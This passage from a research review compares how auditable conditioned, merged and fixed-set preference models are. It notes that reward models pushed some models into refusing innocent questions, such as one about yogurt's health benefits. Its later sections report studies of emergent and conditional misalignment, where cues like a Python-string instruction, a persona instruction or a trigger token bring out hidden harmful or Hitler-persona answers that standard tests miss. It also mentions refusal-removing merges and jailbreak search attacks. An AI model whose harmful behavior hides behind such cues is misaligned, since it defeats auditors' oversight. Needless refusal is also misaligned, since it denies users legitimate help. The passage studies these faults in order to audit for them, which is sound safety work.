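| 0.9 | 4.75 | 11.97 | 6.81 | 12.42 |
| 1 | 8.48 | 13.20 | | |

The largest gaps are near the ends. At a weight of 0.1, the nearest-model method misses the cost by 4.90 points, partly because of how it breaks ties. The weights 0 and 0.2 are equally near, and the method picks the lower one, which is the harmlessness-only model. Using the 0.2 model would have cut the cost gap to 0.43. If all ties had gone upward, the mean gaps would have been about 2.10 in reward and 0.78 in cost, instead of 1.06 and 2.32. Some of the jump in cost between 0 and 0.1 may also come from a difference in training. The training loss divides by the helpfulness weight, so it can't be used at 0, and Tsoi and Dönmez used a model from a different procedure there.

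At 0.9, the merged model scores 6.81 for helpfulness, while the directly trained model scores only 4.75, below both of its neighbors. Three of the ten scores for directly trained models break the rule that optimal scores lie between their neighbors: the cost at 0.1 and the rewards at 0.7 and 0.9. An auditor who tested only the neighbors and trusted the rule would have expected a cost of at most 2.10 at 0.1, but the actual cost was 2.53.

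The miss is small and may be noise. Tsoi and Dönmez trained each model with only one random seed, and their confidence intervals account for the choice of prompts but not for variation between training runs. An auditor still has to deal with that variation, because the developer will probably ship a single run too. All five merges scored between their neighbors on both measures, so in this study the merged models were easier to predict from tests of nearby models than the separately trained ones were. But every merge was at an exact midpoint, and the experiment doesn't show whether a three-to-one merge or a larger model would be as predictable.

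The gaps also don't show the direction of the difference. The merge's largest gap in cost score, 2.82 points at the 0.1 setting, comes from being less harmful than the direct model. At 0.7 and 0.9 it is more harmful, by 0.27 and 0.45 points. A customer who wants the promised balance may care about all three gaps equally, but a safety auditor should care mainly about the last two.

A close match in average cost is also weak evidence about rare harm. Suppose four of a merged model's 700 answers each scored 25 points worse than they should. Its average cost would rise by 0.14, about the size of the smallest cost gap in the study, 0.15 at a weight of 0.5. The merged model at that weight could therefore give several terrible answers that the direct model would not, even though their average costs are close.

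### Conditioned models between the endpoints

Tsoi and Dönmez compared fixed models and merges, so their results can't show how a conditioned model behaves at intermediate weights. Wang and colleagues had tested this in 2024 on much smaller models, with 220 million parameters. They trained the models to summarize news articles under three rewards: similarity to a reference summary, factual consistency and general quality. Their main comparison was with Rewarded Soups, the merging method of Rame and colleagues.

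The comparison covered 13 weightings. Rewarded Soups did better at the three endpoints, which is unsurprising because there it is just a model trained for a single reward. The conditioned model with a full set of parameters per reward did consistently better at the intermediate weightings. An auditor who tested only the endpoints would therefore have wrongly ranked Rewarded Soups higher for most of the range.

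The advantage persisted but was modest with a judge that was not used in training. Wang and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare summaries of 2,000 articles at weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and then with the weights reversed. The full conditioned model won 4.9 percentage points more often than Rewarded Soups, and a version that mixed only the attention layers won 9.5 points more often.

Writing the weights in the prompt worked less well. With a model of 60 million parameters, the results landed on nearly the same point whatever weights the prompt contained. With 770 million parameters, they spread out much better. The prompted models also took about 60,000 training steps to become steerable, while the models that mixed parameters became steerable within 10,000. These models are tiny by current standards, so the results don't show that prompting can't work.

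Newer results with seven-billion-parameter models are mixed. Lee and colleagues put the preference weights in the prompt and got a wide front with their own training method, MAESTRO. They also rebuilt Gupta and colleagues' earlier prompt-based method on the same model, but its front stayed collapsed through four epochs of training. Because Gupta and colleagues had reported a well-spread front with a larger model and full fine-tuning, Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse to their own setup rather than the method.

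An auditor should check for this kind of collapse before counting each setting as a separate test. If the control does almost nothing, testing eleven settings is much like testing one setting eleven times. Clean results would still apply to the current model, but they would not be evidence about a later version in which more training has made the control work.

The closest thing to a direct test of untrained settings in a conditioned model comes from He and colleagues, who trained one model on a finite list of preference vectors and then gave it vectors that were not on the list. They report that it handled the new vectors while maintaining the quality and variety of its solutions. This suggests that the model learned what the weights mean rather than merely memorizing a response to each one.

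The result is less reassuring about any particular setting. He et al. measure the quality of a set of solutions by *hypervolume*, the area (or volume, with more than two objectives) of all the scores that at least one solution equals or beats on every objective. For example, three settings that score (0.4, 0.6), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.4) on two objectives have a hypervolume of 0.33, measured from zero. If the middle setting fails completely and scores (0, 0), the hypervolume is still 0.32, because the other two cover nearly all of the same area. Hypervolume is therefore good for comparing training methods but poor for finding one bad setting among good ones.

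Lee and colleagues found that a conditioned model can respond to objectives it was never trained to balance. They took a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness and changed the text in front of the prompt to ask for a mix of humor and helpfulness. The model's range of behavior was four to five times as wide as the same text produced in the untuned starting model. This is useful to customers, but it means an auditor can't assume that the developer's list of training weightings covers everything the control can do. A fixed set of models has no such input for requesting a new mix, although a user can still ask any model to be funny.

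### The worst-served preference

How well a conditioned model covers its range depends on which weightings it is trained on. Lee and colleagues compared three fixed ways of drawing them: mostly near the middle of the range, evenly, and mostly near the ends. Drawing mostly from the middle worked best for harmlessness and helpfulness but worst for humor and helpfulness, where the front collapsed. A developer can't easily predict which method will suit a given pair of objectives. MAESTRO avoids this choice because its adversary keeps shifting the draws toward the weightings where the model does worst.

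Unusually for this literature, the results include the worst setting as well as the average across settings. Each figure below is a weighted reward averaged over five training runs. The settings are eleven weightings in steps of 0.1, and the worst is the one with the lowest reward.

| Method | Harmless–helpful, average | Harmless–helpful, worst | Summarization, average | Summarization, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
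| Rewarded Soups | 0.976 | 0.293 | 0.329 | −0.274 |
| Bone Soups | 1.124 | 0.407 | 0.645 | −0.184 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.828 | 0.024 | 0.331 | −0.244 |
| Panacea | 0.766 | 0.315 | 0.670 | −0.618 |
| MAESTRO | 1.320 | 0.760 | 0.604 | −0.282 |

Bone Soups merges models trained on uneven mixtures of the rewards. Panacea is a model conditioned on the reward weights through its adapters, and Rewards-in-Context is the target-score method of Yang and colleagues. The summarization task trades off the quality of a short summary against its faithfulness to the original post.

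On harmlessness and helpfulness, MAESTRO is clearly ahead both on average and at its worst setting, and a conditioned model beats both merging methods on the same two measures. But rankings on the two measures can differ sharply. On summarization, Panacea has the best average of the five models and by far the lowest score at its worst setting. On the other task, Rewards-in-Context beats Panacea on average but does much worse at its worst setting. A buyer who looked only at averages would pick the wrong model for a customer who needs the neglected weighting. MAESTRO itself comes fourth of five at the worst setting in summarization, even though it was trained against the worst case. Lee and colleagues explain that the two rewards in that task barely conflict, which leaves little for their method to improve.

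A low weighted reward in the middle of the range also doesn't prove that training was bad, since even the best achievable reward usually dips there. Comparing the conditioned model with a model trained directly at the same weight would help distinguish an unavoidable dip from a training failure. Lee and colleagues trained eleven such models, and in their plots MAESTRO's front matches or exceeds that of the separate models. Unfortunately, their figures for the worst setting omit those eleven models, even though that comparison bears most directly on the choice between one conditioned model and a fixed set.

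### What the training costs

Much of the appeal of conditioned models is that they take little compute to train. On one type of graphics processor, Lee and colleagues needed 101.94 hours to train the eleven separate models, 18.53 hours to train the two models that Rewarded Soups combines, and 8.95 hours to train MAESTRO, the conditioned model. The separate models took about 9.3 hours each, so MAESTRO took slightly less time than one of them. He and colleagues also report that training their conditioned model takes about as much compute as ordinary training for one objective.

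The difference grows quickly with the number of objectives. With three objectives and weights in steps of 0.1, training a fixed model for each of the 66 weightings would take over 600 hours, at 9.3 hours per model. A merged family would need three models, and a conditioned model would still need only one, although it might need longer training to cover the larger range. In practice, the alternative to a conditioned model with 66 settings is therefore probably a much smaller set of fixed models, which is easier to audit largely because it has fewer settings.

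Developers could also use the computing time saved to improve audits. If an auditor suspects that a conditioned model is weak at a weight of 0.3, the developer can train one reference model at that weight in about nine hours of computing and compare the two. The comparison would show whether the weakness comes from sharing parameters across settings, but it wouldn't reveal a harm that both models share.

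### When the scores themselves mislead

In most of these experiments, a model's answers are scored by the same kind of reward model that trained it. Lee and colleagues checked how much this matters by rescoring every method's existing answers with reward models that none of the methods had trained on. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but the front for Rewards-in-Context fell well inside those of the other methods on both datasets. Rewards-in-Context had apparently learned to reproduce the scores of its particular reward models without learning much about harmlessness or helpfulness in general.

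The re-scoring also exposed a fault that all the methods shared. On one dataset, models with a high weight on harmlessness refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The original reward model rewarded these refusals, while the new one penalized them. Because the fault came from the reward model, training a separate model for each weight would not have removed it.

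The yogurt refusals earned a high reward but were bad answers. An answer can also lose reward by being dull or badly organized without hurting anyone. So when Wang and colleagues find that merged models fall short on reward at intermediate weights, the finding is about quality. It doesn't show that merged models hide more harm, or that a conditioned model with higher rewards hides less.

These tests can also miss behavior that appears only between the settings they try. *MATO* (Luo, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested a method for steering a model between humor and helpfulness at six settings, with weights in steps of 0.2, and scored the answers with two reward models. Lee and colleagues used eleven settings. Either grid has enough points to draw a Pareto front. But the invented chemistry assistant that gives false advice only at weights between 0.32 and 0.38 would pass at every point on both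 grids, and its average rewards might be excellent.

### Safety across merges

Other studies directly measure unsafe behavior in merged models. Most of them mix a safe model with something else, such as a skill or an earlier version of itself, rather than merging models trained for competing preferences. The averaging is much the same, so they still give some idea of how safety changes between the endpoints.

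Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) report the most reassuring results in *When Skills Meet Safety*. They built 120 merged models from three base models by adding either a mathematics skill or an "uncensored" fine-tune, which removes refusals, at five strengths from 0.2 to 1. They sent each model 400 harmful requests and counted how often it complied. Before merging, Qwen complied with 20% of the requests, Llama with 17%, and Mistral, which had the weakest safety training, with 48%.

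Adding mathematics did not make Qwen or Llama less safe at any strength. Their compliance rates fell, to as low as 9% and 7%, though Ma and colleagues attribute most of the drop to how the judges scored copyright requests. The uncensored fine-tune raised the rates steadily with its strength, up to 61% for Qwen and 54% for Llama. For these two models, a few tests along the range would have given a good idea of the rest. Both additions made Mistral less safe, with rates between 51% and 65%, so even a harmless skill weakened its already weak safeguards.

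Ma and colleagues then attacked some of the models with a program that searches for text to add to a request until the model complies. On a sample of 50 requests, the attack raised compliance from 10–24% to 28–38% for Qwen's mathematics merges, while Llama's stayed at 12% or less. Merging didn't create the weakness, because the original Qwen complied with 48% under attack. The merges had looked equally safe on the fixed requests, so the results are a reason to doubt fixed lists of test prompts more than merging.

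Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, found a much less gradual change. They merged instruction-tuned models, which have had safety training, with the raw pre-trained models they came from. On ToxiGen, a toxicity test on which higher scores are safer, the merges of Gemma-3-12B scored as follows:

| Share of the instruction-tuned model | ToxiGen score |
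|---|---|
| 0 | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 |
| 0.6 | 45.9 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 |
| 0.8 | 58.1 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 |
| 1 | 86.4 |

A straight line between the two endpoints would predict a score of about 82 at a share of 0.9, but the real score was 58.2. About two-thirds of the safety gain therefore disappeared in the first tenth of the way back toward the raw model. With Qwen-2.5-7B, the whole gain disappeared in that first tenth. A test of ordinary usefulness would have shown little sign of the loss. In the paper's main merges of Gemma-3-12B, instruction-following accuracy fell only from 77.1% to 76.2% as the share dropped from 1 to 0.9.

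Hu and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with a separate multiple-choice test, and scores barely changed across the merges. They conclude that no merge is less safe than the raw model, which anyone can already download, but their results don't quite support this. Every Qwen merge scored below the raw model on ToxiGen, by up to 2.5 points, and several merges of both models showed slightly more hazardous knowledge than either parent. These differences are small and may be noise. The extra knowledge could also be a side effect of the general accuracy gains that the paper reports for merged models. Even so, an auditor can't assume that a merge's scores will fall between those of its parents.

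Merging two models in equal parts need not produce an equal mixture of their behavior, either. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a one-billion-parameter model, one to grade how harmful a medical request is on a four-level scale and the other to refuse attempts to get around its safeguards. The grading model was right 77% of the time, and the refusing model refused 88% of attacks. When the two were merged equally by any of four methods, the merged model still refused 81–85% of attacks but graded at most 12.9% of requests correctly, which is worse than guessing.

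Grading seems to have collapsed mainly because refusal training had changed the parameters in every layer four to five times as much as training for grading had, so half of the refusal change outweighed half of the grading change. Choudhary and colleagues repeated the experiment with equal amounts of training data, and grading still collapsed under three of the four methods. They tested only equal weights on one small model, and a different weighting might have preserved both skills. Still, an audit that tested only refusals would have passed all four merges, even though they had mostly lost the ability to tell a mild request from a dangerous one.

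The method of merging can matter as much as the weights. Ma and colleagues added one skill at a time and got almost the same compliance rates from four methods. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler, 2026) combined five specialists, one of them trained for safety, and found large differences between methods. With four-billion-parameter models, plain averaging produced a model that refused 25.5% of harmful requests, while a method that discards small changes and resolves conflicts between the specialists before averaging produced one that refused 53.5%. When the specialists had trained for five times as long, the figures were 6% and 64%. Each comparison used the same specialists and weights, so an auditor's approval of a merged family under one method is no good reason to approve it under another.

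## Experiments on behavior that the standard test misses

The experiments on intermediate settings mostly gave models ordinary prompts and scored the answers on the objectives the developers had trained for. Such a test can miss a fault even at a setting the auditor has checked. The control may change something that no scorer measures, or the model may misbehave only when a prompt contains a cue that the test questions lack.

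### What else changes when a user asks for a change

A *side effect* is a change in behavior that a setting causes but does not specify. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from *miscalibration*, which means moving too far or not far enough in the requested direction. The researchers asked language models to rewrite passages from news articles, novels, social media and plot synopses. They scored each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, using fixed formulas so that errors by an AI judge couldn't distort the scores.

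The original text has scores z₀, the request specifies scores z\*, and the rewrite has scores ẑ. The total error is the distance between z\* and ẑ. Chang and colleagues split this error into a part along the requested move, from z₀ to z\*, and a part at right angles to it. Miscalibration is the first part divided by the length of the requested move. The side-effect score is the second part divided by the length of the actual move, from z₀ to ẑ.

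Suppose a passage scores 0.3 for both difficulty and formality, and a user wants to raise its difficulty to 0.7 without changing its formality. The rewrite scores 0.6 on both. Its difficulty is 0.1 below the target, and the requested change was 0.4, so its miscalibration is 0.25. Its formality also rose by 0.3, out of a total movement of about 0.42, so its side-effect score is 0.71.

Those numbers are invented, but the side-effect score is typical of a good model. Llama-3.3-70B had the best median side-effect score of the Llama models, 0.718, across 2,048 requests, each to change three of the four attributes. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 0.455 for the 70-billion-parameter version, but the larger size did little to reduce side effects. More detailed prompts did not solve the problem either, even when they told the model to change nothing else.

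When users asked Llama-3.3-70B for harder text and didn't mention formality, the text usually became more formal too. The median error was 0.404 for requests to move difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 for requests to move them in opposite directions. A preference control could have the same kind of side effect. If the cautious answers in a training set are also vague, a higher weight on harmlessness may make the chemistry assistant vaguer about everything.

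Chang and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B to follow such requests, using reinforcement learning on difficulty and formality alone. The trained model is a kind of conditioned model because one network learns to follow many settings, but its settings are phrases such as "slightly more formal" rather than preference weights. They tried three rewards. The table gives average errors on new passages, where lower is better.

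| Llama-3.1-8B | Total error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Rewarded for low total error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Rewarded for low miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Rewarded for low side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

The third row is the most relevant to preference training, which usually rewards only the named objectives. With that kind of reward, the control became more accurate, but its side effects more than doubled. The side-effect figure before training was low partly because the model returned the passage unchanged in 13.2% of cases, which produces no side effects. An auditor therefore needs to see both the control's accuracy and its side effects.

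Chang and colleagues also report that training almost closed the gap in side effects between requests that follow the usual link between difficulty and formality and requests that go against it. The gap closed mainly because the score for requests that follow the link worsened from 0.216 to 0.322, while the score for requests that go against it barely improved, from 0.330 to 0.317.

### Controls that act inside the model

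*Activation steering* changes a model's behavior by adding a vector to its internal activations as it runs. The vector's strength is adjustable, like a preference weight. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering one behavior changes others. They studied 67 behaviors, including concision, thoroughness and refusal, in three open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. For each behavior they could steer reliably, they ran 96 prompts at five strengths, and another language model rated every answer from 1 to 4 on each of the 67 behaviors.

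Ong and colleagues found a statistically significant effect in 33% to 50% of the pairs they tested, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behavior. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Vectors with random directions moved the ratings by only about 0.007 points, so the effects are not just noise from disturbing the model. A single pattern, in which answers became more elaborate or more terse, accounted for about 64% of the variation. An auditor who knows this pattern can guess many side effects in advance, but roughly half of the significant effects stayed about the same after the researchers removed it from the data.

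The effects often ran in only one direction. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had opposite signs. In one model, for example, steering toward thoroughness made answers disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough. The similarity between two vectors is the same in both directions, so a developer can't use it to check whether two controls interfere. A vector's similarity to the refusal vector did not help predict whether steering with it would weaken refusals.

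As steering strength increased, the average ratings moved along nearly straight lines, so for a control like this, testing a few strengths gives a good deal of information about those in between. By contrast, the merges of Gemma-3-12B, one of the same three models, lost most of their safety gain in the first tenth of the way back to the raw model. However, Ong and colleagues had first restricted each vector to strengths that didn't garble the text, and the average over 96 prompts can follow a straight line even if the rating for one of them jumps suddenly.

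*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a test suite called SteerScope to compare 23 methods of making two Gemma-2 models express a given concept in their answers, including activation steering, prompting and fine-tuning. A judge rates the expression of the concept from 0 to 2, and eleven other measures track side effects on things like fluency, mathematics, social bias and resistance to harmful requests. Among methods with adjustable strength, stronger control generally came with more side effects. No activation method expressed the concept more strongly than a well-written prompt without also doing more damage on the average of the eleven measures.

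That average gives resistance to harmful requests one-eleventh of the weight, so it's a poor summary for a safety audit. The methods also ranked differently depending on the side effect. At low strengths, some methods improved behaviors they weren't aimed at. Reversing the vector removed or reversed those improvements, which suggests that the concepts are linked inside the model and that steering does more than add random damage.

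Yang and colleagues repeated some tests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table gives results for five of the methods on the smaller model, with changes measured against the unsteered model in the same language. "Relevance" is a 0-to-2 rating of whether the answer addresses the user's request.

| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other languages | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages |
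|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Fine-tuned adapter | 1.08 | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

HyperSteer, an activation method, worked about equally well in every language, but it reduced relevance twice as much outside English as in English. A tester who checked only that the control still worked in Korean would have missed the larger loss.

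The last two rows are relevant to the comparison with fixed models because fine-tuning a model toward a concept builds in that tendency, much like one member of a fixed set. These models had side effects too, and full fine-tuning lost more relevance in English than either activation method, although its figures cover only 13 concepts and the others cover 50. A fixed set therefore doesn't avoid side effects, but it has the advantage that each model's side effects don't change. Measuring 67 behaviors in six fixed models gives 402 average scores, while measuring them at 101 settings of a conditioned model gives 6,767.

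### Asking for a setting and getting it

A control can also fail to deliver the setting its user chose. Cheng and colleagues tested this for formality, using their sampling theorem, which gives the number of tests needed to find the outcomes a control can produce. They asked three small language models for stories at a given formality level between 0 and 1, measured each story's level with a separate scorer, and gave the model up to four rounds of corrections. Each correction stated the requested level and the story's measured level. They counted a level as controllable only if a user could get within 0.1 of it from at least 90% of opening messages.

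With no examples in the prompt, none of the three models covered the whole range after five turns, and all leaned toward formal text. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the whole range, but SmolLM3-3B still did not. The models often overshot when corrected, so a story that was too formal became too casual on the next turn.

A model can cover much of a range without reliably hitting a requested level within it. Cheng and colleagues also tested Qwen models of up to 14 billion parameters without examples. The largest covered more of the range than the smaller ones, but it missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for picking a level at random. Models did much better on simpler tasks, and Gemma3-4B was almost perfect at producing odd or even numbers and strings of a given length. Image models had more trouble. When asked for between 0 and 20 objects,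 the best one missed the requested number by a median of 3.5, and none of them controlled color saturation.

A control with wide coverage and poor calibration is awkward to audit. The auditor has to test many settings because they produce different behavior, and can't rely on a setting's label to predict that behavior. For example, an auditor who wants to know how the assistant behaves at moderate formality can't request 0.5 and assume the answers will be moderately formal.

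None of these four studies varied preference weights. Chang and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues used prompts, Ong and colleagues used activation steering, and SteerScope used both, along with fine-tuning. Developers train conditioned models to follow their control, but most of the models in these studies had no such training, so the sizes of the errors probably don't carry over. The result from the reward experiment is more likely to carry over, because a reward that covers only the named objectives doesn't penalize changes in other behavior.

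### Misaligned answers that need a cue

*Conditional misalignment*, the study of poisoned fish recipes, examines faults that, unlike side effects, stay hidden even from an auditor who measures the right behavior. It builds on *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in general. For example, a model that learns to write insecure code without warning the user may also praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice.

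Dubiński and colleagues examined three ways of preventing this: mixing the bad examples with good ones, training the model on good examples afterwards, and *inoculation prompting*. In inoculation prompting, the training prompts contain an instruction that asks for the bad behavior or explains it. The developer leaves the instruction out when people use the model, hoping that the model won't show the bad behavior without it.

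The standard test consists of eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world or what it would wish for. Dubiński and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each question, and GPT-4o graded them from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values. Coherent answers that scored below 30 counted as misaligned. The researchers then repeated the questions with a cue from the training data. For models trained on insecure code, the cue was an instruction to write the answer inside a Python string, though the questions still had nothing to do with programming.

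| Training | Model | Misaligned, standard test | Misaligned, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% good chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% good chat | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chats | GPT-4o | near zero | 0.41% |
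| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near zero | 7.1% |

Mixing good examples into the training data hid misalignment much more than it reduced it. Cutting the insecure code from 90% to 20% of the data lowered GPT-4o's misalignment rate under the cue by less than three percentage points, and some misalignment remained even at 5%. The same pattern appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1, and also when the bad data was poor security advice. In the security-advice case, the cue was a request to explain things as if to a complete beginner.

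An auditor who knows the cue needs far fewer prompts to find misalignment. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 real prompts to the 20% GPT-4o model contains the Python instruction, and that the model never misbehaves without it. An auditor who samples real prompts at random needs about 13,400 of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer, compared with 12 if every prompt includes the instruction.

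Misaligned behavior isn't always limited to prompts that contain the cue. In the recipe experiment, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to several ordinary questions even when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous. Those answers would have given an auditor some warning, whereas the GPT-4o version with 20% poisonous recipes would have given none.

Training on good examples afterwards worked much better than mixing them in. After 10,000 good examples, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers under the cue fell to 0.41%, compared with the 22.3% above, though this was still about ten times its rate without the cue. The remaining misalignment was concentrated in two of the eight questions, so an auditor who asked eight different questions might have missed it even with the cue.

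The result in the last row of the table corrects an earlier finding. The researchers who discovered emergent misalignment had also trained models on prompts that asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. They found no broad misalignment and took this as a sign that the stated purpose made the code harmless to learn from. When Dubiński and colleagues put the standard questions in a similar classroom setting, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time and GPT-4o only 0.3% of the time. The same training data can therefore make one model misaligned when a cue is present and have almost no such effect on another.

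### Single questions do not follow the average

Averaged over the eight questions, misalignment under the Python cue rose steadily with the share of insecure code in training, but the pattern differed on some individual questions. On the question about having one wish, GPT-4o's misalignment rate fell at some points as the share of insecure code rose. On other questions, the rate peaked at an intermediate share, or stayed low and then jumped. Dubiński and colleagues trained six separate models at shares of 20%, 50% and 90% to check that this wasn't chance, and the confidence intervals at the peaks and troughs did not overlap.

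Nobody can change the share of bad training data after training, so it is not a preference setting. But the members of a fixed set can differ in their training data in much the same way. If a developer trains each member on a different mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness examples, and some of the helpfulness examples are bad, these results give an auditor reason to test every member. One model may answer a question unsafely even when the models on either side of it appear to answer it safely.

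### When a training instruction becomes the cue

Of the three remedies, inoculation prompting most resembles the training of a conditioned model, because the developer deliberately ties a behavior to something in the input. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in every prompt. Without any instruction, the finished model looked well aligned. As expected, it misbehaved when they restored the training instruction, but it also misbehaved when told that it was "a maximally truth-seeking AI" or a direct, honest assistant. These last two descriptions did not cause misbehavior in the original GPT-4.1 or in a version trained on secure code.

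Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on 90 innocuous questions and answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 examples shared an unusual answer format. Without inoculation, models asked for their name in that format said they were Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then inoculated ten models by training them with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no instruction at test time, seven of the ten said they were Hitler at most 1% of the time. When the instruction was included, the rate was close to 100%, higher than the 31% without inoculation.

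The inoculated models also answered as Hitler at substantial rates when told *never* to adopt unexpected characters. Under the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate varied by training run, from zero in some models to as high as 90% in others. With a different inoculation instruction, only close paraphrases of that instruction worked as cues. An auditor therefore can't reuse one list of cues on every model, even when all the models were trained on the same data.

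Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, found the same kind of gap in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, trained on five sets of bad advice. It averaged 1.2% misaligned answers with no instruction and 48.1% with the malicious-assistant instruction. They also found that similar wording was an unreliable guide to which prompts would bring the behavior back. Prompts that put the model in a similar internal state were more likely to do so, but an auditor can check that state only with access to the model's internals.

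O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) came even closer to a conditioned model in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. They added a new token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter model and trained the model on documents saying that AI systems may behave unsafely when the token is present and must behave normally otherwise. They then trained it on harmful financial, medical and sports advice, always with the token in the prompt, and tested it without the token.

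The token only partly controlled the harmful behavior. Without it, the model gave harmful advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model trained without the special documents. On six broader tests, the average misalignment rate was 17% instead of 41%. But prompts that resembled the training prompts raised the rate again, even without the token. Blocking the token would therefore not be enough, because a provider can't also block every ordinary sentence that resembles those prompts. The results also did not carry over reliably to 30-billion and 550-billion-parameter models, and plain inoculation prompting did better overall.

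These findings are relevant to Rewards-in-Context, which labels harmful training responses with their low harmlessness scores. Inoculation prompting similarly pairs bad behavior with text that explains it. If the two methods are similar enough, ordinary text that slightly resembles a low score could trigger harmful behavior even when the model is set to be safe, though none of these studies tested this.

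### Milder results when the model writes its own examples

Most of these experiments trained a model on text it had not written. In *on-policy* training, the model learns from its own answers. Dubiński and colleagues compared the two using false answers to trivia questions. Their inoculation instruction told the model to get trivia wrong and answer everything else truthfully. The table shows the rate of misaligned answers to the eight standard questions when that instruction was restored.

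| Model | Trained on another model's answers | Trained on its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.1% | 15.1% |

On-policy training, in which a model trains on its own answers, helped DeepSeek a great deal, GPT-4.1 somewhat and Qwen hardly at all. After this training, GPT-4.1 showed no misalignment when given instructions that only resembled the original ones. It also did better in the classroom setting, where on-policy training cut its misalignment rate under the cue from 8.0% to zero for insecure code and from 11.6% to zero for bad security advice.

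Training on answers that included reasoning also seemed to help DeepSeek, whose rate under the restored instruction was 3.1%. Most of the improvement didn't depend on the reasoning text, because the rate fell to 6.3% even when Dubiński and colleagues deleted the reasoning and kept the answers. Qwen's rate after training with reasoning was 17.0%, no better than before.

Some conditioned models, such as those trained with Wang and colleagues' on-policy method, probably belong with the milder cases. Rewards-in-Context learns largely from existing responses and may carry more risk. But Dubiński and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning itself, and Qwen's results give reason not to rely on on-policy training for any particular model.

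### Does sharing one set of parameters make it worse?

These experiments show that one set of parameters can hold two very different patterns of behavior, with a cue determining which one appears. This is a reason to worry about conditioned models, which must hold many patterns by design. Suppose some of the chemistry assistant's helpfulness examples contain reckless advice. A conditioned model uses the parameters trained on those examples even when it is set to full harmlessness, so a cue might still bring out the reckless advice. In a fixed set, a developer can train the harmlessness-only model without those examples, so no cue can bring out reckless advice learned from them.

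That protection covers only the models trained without the bad data. In a set with helpfulness weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, five of the six models learn from the helpfulness objective. Any of those five could have a cued fault, since Dubiński and colleagues found such faults in models without a preference control. A fixed set may also be harder to search for cues. If cues vary between training runs as much as they did in the Hitler experiment, an auditor has to search each of the six models separately. In a conditioned model, a cue that works at one setting may well work at others, because every setting uses the same parameters.

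A conditioned model could also make a hidden behavior easier to find. If bad behavior becomes attached to the preference setting itself, the auditor can look for it by testing the full range of settings. A cue in the prompt, such as a question about a fishing trip, is harder to find because nothing the provider lists would point to it. The worst case for a conditioned model is a fault that needs both a particular setting and a particular cue. With eleven settings and 100 candidate cues, an auditor has 1,100 combinations to test, compared with 600 for six fixed models.

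Some direct evidence suggests that objectives interfere when they share parameters, but it comes from reward models, not assistants. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compares reward models trained on helpfulness alone, harmlessness alone and both together. The combined models did not consistently match the specialized ones. This is a loss of accuracy that an ordinary test can detect, not evidence that the combined models hide bad behavior until a cue appears.

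### What a direct comparison would need

In a direct test, researchers would plant known bad examples in the training data for one objective, such as helpfulness. They would then use the same base model and data to train a conditioned model and a set of fixed models covering the same range of weights. They would also train both kinds without the bad examples, because otherwise they couldn't tell a hidden fault from the ordinary effect of asking for more helpfulness and less caution.

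Researchers would then test every setting with and without the cue. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) does this for models without a preference control, testing each one first with no special instruction and then with the training instruction restored. A preference control requires more testing because the comparison has to be repeated at each setting. With eight questions and 100 answers to each, both with and without the cue, eleven settings of a conditioned model take 17,600 answers and six fixed models take 9,600.

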